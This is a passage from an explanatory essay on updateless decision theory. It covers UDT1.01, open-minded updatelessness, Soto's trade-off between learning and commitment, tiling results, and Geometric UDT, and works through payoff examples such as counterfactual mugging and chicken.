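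An agent's policy mostly lacks entries for the outputs of long computations. To fill in the policy, the agent has to compute estimates of things like how much it gains by keeping secrets. If such a computation had come out differently, the agent would have written a different policy, so the output influences its action as much as a forecast does. The agent could add an entry for every possible output, but filling in the larger policy would take further computations, and the policy would have no entries for their outputs.

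The tables are also enormous. An agent that observes one bit at each of 20 steps can meet about a million histories. It needs about a trillion numbers to describe how its action in each history affects every other history. UDT1.01 reduces this to roughly a million by tracking only how each future choice affects the agent's present expected utility. The agent can learn that keeping secrets tends to raise its expected utility without working out in which situations it does so.

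Ordinarily, an agent should wait for information before it chooses. If x is what it will learn, then

max over a of E[U(x, a)] ≤ E[max over a of U(x, a)].

On the left, the agent picks a single action to use for all x, and on the right, it picks the best action for each x. In the umbrella example, the left side is −1 and the right side is −0.7. According to the UDT1.01 posts, logical inductors similarly come to expect better results from thinking longer, but only on a doubtful assumption. The assumption is that the value of committing to an action now is no higher than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to that action. It fails against an opponent who can see a commitment made today but can't predict what the agent would decide tomorrow. The weak predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor is roughly such an opponent.

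UDT1.01 therefore uses different beliefs for different effects of an action:

- For effects on the future, the agent uses its current beliefs.
- For effects on something earlier, such as a prediction, it uses the beliefs of the past self that the decision affects.
- For effects on branches that didn't happen, it uses the beliefs of its latest self that didn't yet know which branch it was in.

A further term corrects for cases where the earlier self expected the later one to overlook the special power of early commitments.

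The general idea is for the agent to defer to its most recent past self that could still have committed and hadn't yet seen the effects of the decision. A later self would consider the matter settled, and an earlier one would have preferred to wait and learn more. The agent can't consult its future selves. It also can't consult a self in a world where π has different digits, since there may be no fact about what that self would believe.

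In the mugging, the relevant self is the agent just before the toss, who has far more information about Omega than an inductor has at stage 19. With a digit of π, there may be no clear moment that corresponds to "just before the toss", because the price of "odd" can move gradually away from ½ as the market learns.

The agent does not always keep its promises to its earlier selves. Suppose that after tails it finds that it needs the $100 to prevent a loss of $1,000,000. Its earlier self expected a policy of paying to earn ½ × $10,000 = $5,000 from the heads branch. Weighted by the same probability, paying now costs ½ × $1,000,000 = $500,000, so the agent keeps the money.

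The author proves that, whatever the agent does in a plannable situation, mixing in a little UDT1.01 helps at least as much as mixing in a little of any rival. But they call the assumptions "concerningly strong", and they couldn't connect UDT1.01 to a logical inductor. They also say they are still somewhat confused about when an agent should defer to its past self.

### Becoming aware of something new

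An early self may also have missed a possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and SMK, is about what an updateless agent should do when it later discovers one. A *closed-minded* agent keeps its old policy. This can leave it without instructions, for example if it discovers a rule that forbids the action it had planned.

An *open-minded* agent revises its prior to the one it should have had at the outset, had it been aware of everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that looks best under the revised prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. This differs from ordinary updating because the agent adds the new possibility to its prior without conditioning on the observation that brought it to mind. In a logical inductor, the analogous step would be to add the missing hypothesis to the early deductive state without adding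 the observation.

The simplest example is a game of chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first. He can dare or swerve, and Alice sees his move before she makes her own. A normal predictor works out Alice's policy and responds in the way that suits him best. If she would dare even after seeing him dare, he swerves. A "crazy" predictor dares whatever her policy is. Suppose Alice gets 1 if only she dares, −1 if only he dares, and −10 if they crash. (The crash value is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic.)

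At first, Alice has only thought of normal predictors, so she plans to dare whatever happens and expects to get 1. Then she sees the predictor dare, and the possibility of a crazy one occurs to her. Let p be the prior probability she now thinks she should have given it. Her two policies are worth

dare after seeing him dare: (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p
swerve after seeing him dare: −1.

Swerving is better if p is above 2/11, or about 18%. At p = ½, the results are as follows.

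| What Alice does after seeing him dare | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 1 | −10 | −4.5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An open-minded Alice swerves, but a normal predictor can take advantage of this. He knows that if he dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he dares, and she gets −1 instead of 1. Macé and colleagues call such an agent exploitable. They define two versions of open-mindedness. The *ex-ante optimal* version always follows the best policy according to the revised prior, even when this leaves it exploitable. The *unexploitable* version revises its policy unless doing so would make it exploitable. Here the unexploitable Alice keeps daring and averages −4.5.

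The essay favours the ex-ante optimal version because, in the table, swerving loses Alice 2 points against a normal predictor but saves her 9 against a crazy one. She is still updateless. At p = 10%, daring is worth −0.1 on average, so she dares even after seeing the predictor dare, and crashes if he is crazy. An updateful Alice would swerve after seeing him dare, whatever the value of p.

One commenter, who wrote the original post on *commitment races*, objected that agents could now race to influence each other's priors. In a commitment race, each agent tries to bind itself first so that the others have to respond. If acting crazy makes others revise their priors and give way, agents have a reason to act crazy. The reply in the comments was that an Alice who had known about crazy predictors from the start would also have chosen to swerve. This answers the charge that open-mindedness makes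 her worse off than full awareness would, but agents still have an incentive to act crazy.

The essay also leaves open how to set the revised prior. One popular rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. Critics argue that it can't hold in general, because what the agent has just thought of may be evidence about those possibilities. An open-minded agent might also want to become closed-minded if others find a fixed policy easier to predict, since that would make the policy a more effective commitment.

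### Soto's case against a general solution

In his 2024 essay, Soto argues that every version of updatelessness faces a trade-off between learning and commitment. Learning a digit of π may help an agent with many tasks it can't foresee. But once its decisions depend on that digit, the version of the agent that would have found it odd and the version that would have found it even may stop cooperating with each other. The same applies to every other piece of information, so there are many partly updateless theories, which differ in what they update on.

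Soto argues against learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on the information, the agent has already lost the benefit of committing beforehand. If it doesn't, learning the information made no difference.

He thinks this matters most when several agents bargain. Suppose two agents play chicken with the payoffs above, where each gets 0 if both swerve, and each decides from its prior without studying the other. If an agent thinks the other will swerve with probability q, its expected payoff is 11q − 10 for committing to dare and q − 1 for swerving. Daring looks better when q is above 90%. Two agents that are each 95% sure the other will swerve therefore both commit, expecting 0.45, and each get −10. Either could have avoided the crash by learning more, but each chose not to because it might then have given way.

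Soto argues that agents that always update can lose their resources to others who exploit them, so he does not conclude that agents should always update. He compares committing from a prior to a risky bet that succeeds only if the prior is right. He is unsure which kind of agent would last longer. He thinks advanced AI systems are unlikely to all settle on one high level of updatelessness and so avoid such conflicts. He sees open-minded updatelessness as a way to explore which partial commitments look safe, but not as a way to remove the trade-off, though he notes that others disagree.

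A reader of the essay proposed a simple rule, that an agent should update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so commitment races should come to a reasonable end. It still pays Omega when Omega flips an ordinary coin, but refuses when Omega instead uses a digit of π that the agent has computed. The reader doubted that cases of the second kind are common and was willing to accept the loss.

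The proposal also does badly in Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent learns the prediction by computing it. An agent that updates on computations therefore takes both boxes and gets about $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. In practice, an agent seems more likely to meet a weaker predictor that it can simulate than to meet Omega with a distant digit.

Soto, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, objected that there is no sharp distinction between computational and empirical information. For example, one agent might compute the trillionth digit of π while another reads it in a printed table. Both learn that it is even, and the same sentence may enter the deductive state in both cases. Yet under the proposed rule, only the second agent pays Omega.

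The reader replied that one can still use the input channel to define an agent that is updateless about what comes in from outside and updateful about what it calculates. Another commenter distinguished the two kinds of uncertainty by noting that unlimited computing power would settle every such calculation but wouldn't reveal how a coin fell. The rule can therefore be made precise, but the agent's answer then depends on how it learned a fact. Soto's more serious worry was that other agents might refuse to follow the rule and take advantage of those that did.

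### When an updateless agent leaves itself alone

One argument for updatelessness is reflective stability. An agent that foresees a counterfactual mugging would rather replace an updateful theory. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an updateless agent would keep its own decision procedure. They say a property *tiles* if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it over time. They present their results as mathematical sketches.

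Dai's theory has two versions, UDT 1.0 (the original) and UDT 1.1 (the revision that chooses the whole policy at once). Because UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button twice. Its memory is erased between tries, but it gets a message with the number of the current try. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and anything else earns nothing. If an agent using UDT 1.0 expects its other choice to be red, it presses red.

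The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, *policy fairness*, under which utility depends only on how the agent effectively behaves and not on the procedure that produces the behaviour. For any policy that has the agent rewrite part of itself, there is another that has it only pretend to do so and then behave the same way. By fairness, the two policies are equally good, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

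Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. They want a result for agents that can't predict exactly what they will do later. For UDT 1.0, they first assume that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly. The theorem follows, but they concede that this comes close to assuming that the agent trusts its decisions.

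Their third theorem has the agent reason about its own rule. It makes five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response doesn't modify anything further.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Forcing a later response is worth the same as pretending to force it and then giving that response anyway.
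- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent expects its method for picking the later half of the best pair of actions to do at least as well as the best pair it could name.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action it would pick alone is also the one it would pick as part of the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which action this will produce.

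Suppose the agent is considering an action that would force a certain later response. Fairness implies that this action is worth no more than the best pair of an ordinary action now and a response later. The faith and coordination assumptions imply that the agent expects to do at least as well by taking a suitable ordinary action and letting its later self apply UDT 1.0. The agent already knows that its later self will do so, so it gains nothing by forcing the response.

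Demski and colleagues call the faith assumption too strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also call the limits on self-modification severe. The theorems take the agent's prior as given, so they do not settle how much the agent should know when it chooses a policy. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that trusted its later self to act on them would be relying on nonsense.

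A variant of the mugging suggests what a better prior would do. Omega uses a biased coin, with every bias equally likely, and shows the agent some practice tosses. It then tosses the coin again, asking for $10 if it lands heads and paying $100 if it lands tails and the agent would have paid after heads. In one version, the $100 depends on what the agent would have done *after seeing the same practice tosses*. The agent should pay only if its updated probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten practice tosses that all land heads, that probability is 11/12, so the agent should refuse.

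In the other version, Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the runs of practice tosses the agent might have seen. For each unit of a run's probability, being willing to pay after that run adds $50 to the agent's average and costs at most $10, so the agent should pay even after ten heads. The updateless rule disregards the evidence here, though it uses it in the earlier version, because Omega considers something different in each.

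An updateless agent with a good prior can therefore learn from experience without updating in the formal sense. Demski and colleagues would like logical inductors to treat computations similarly, using a result unless there is a reason not to. One obstacle is that there is no clear list of possible observations. They describe an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat, *Bayesian logical induction*, which treats tomorrow's complete list of prices as the agent's next observation. The market assigns probabilities to possible price lists, and each day it conditions in the ordinary way on the list that appears. This formally defines a prior the agent can return to, but does not yet ensure that the prior is sensible. The constraints allow the market to be certain that its prices will never change, and in that case any change is an observation of probability zero. Demski and colleagues conjecture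 that further constraints would help.

### Geometric UDT

Demski's *Geometric UDT* keeps the updateless rule but protects some of the agent's hypotheses from being outweighed by the prior. It explicitly models some of the ideas in open-minded updatelessness.

Its example is an AI that has to learn whether humans value puppies or rainbows. The two hypotheses are equally likely at first, and the AI will soon be able to tell which is true. Filling a world with what humans value is worth 90 if that is puppies and 100 if it is rainbows. The last column of the table below shows the case where, under each hypothesis, humans care just as much about what the AI would have made if the other hypothesis had been true. Demski calls such hypotheses *nosy neighbours*.

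| Policy | Each hypothesis cares only about its own world | Each cares about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever humans turn out to want | 95 | 95 |

In the middle column, an agent following the updateless rule learns what humans want and provides it. *Geometric UDT* shows that with nosy neighbours, the agent always makes rainbows, even after finding that humans want puppies.

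Demski treats this as a bargaining problem. He divides the prior into hypotheses H_1, H_2 and so on, and takes as a fallback the policy σ_b that an updateful agent would follow. The chosen policy is

σ* = argmax over σ of Π over i of (E[U | H_i, σ] − E[U | H_i, σ_b]),

where Π means that the terms are multiplied together. Each term is what one hypothesis gains compared with the fallback. The aim is a policy that benefits the hypotheses jointly without sacrificing any of them.

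In the last column, the fallback gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Making more puppies would lower the value for the rainbow hypothesis, and making more rainbows would lower it for the puppy hypothesis, so no trade benefits both. The AI can keep making what humans want. If a certain world mattered more under one hypothesis than under the other, a trade could make both better off than the updateful policy would.

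How the designer divides the prior determines how updateful the agent is. Counterfactual mugging shows this clearly. If heads and tails belong to a single hypothesis, the product has one term, a policy of paying gains $4,950 over the fallback of refusing, and the agent pays. This is the ordinary updateless rule. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying gains 10,000 under heads and loses 100 under tails. The product is −1,000,000, against 0 for refusing, so the agent refuses. (A later essay by Demski at one point uses "updateful" for both extremes, but its conclusion agrees with this calculation: a single hypothesis gives updateless behaviour.)

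An agent with a finely divided prior is still updateless in some cases. In the symmetrical mugging, where Omega asks for $100 after either result, a policy of always paying gains $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the agent pays even if its updateful fallback would refuse. The agent therefore accepts the commitments that Demski called all-upside but rejects the gamble in the ordinary mugging.

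The designer now makes the agent refuse or pay in these examples by picking a partition instead of a stage f(n). Demski thinks of this choice as separating possibilities that might differ in what the agent ought to care about. Someone who cares only about the world they actually live in would put heads and tails in separate parts.

A commenter objected to the puppies example, arguing that if both hypotheses about human values give equal weight to both worlds, the AI should always make rainbows because that has the highest expected value. Demski agreed that this would be right if humans valued "half puppies, half rainbows". But if humans have one true set of values and don't know which, he prefers a policy that guarantees a decent result either way. His answer depends on wanting that guarantee, since the expected-value calculation favors always making rainbows.

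The formula also has technical faults. If two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, any gain under one is a loss under the other. A policy that does better under other hypotheses but leaves these two unchanged still has a product of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer it to the fallback. Another commenter noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the rule could choose a policy that is worse under both hypotheses unless the designer excludes such policies beforehand.
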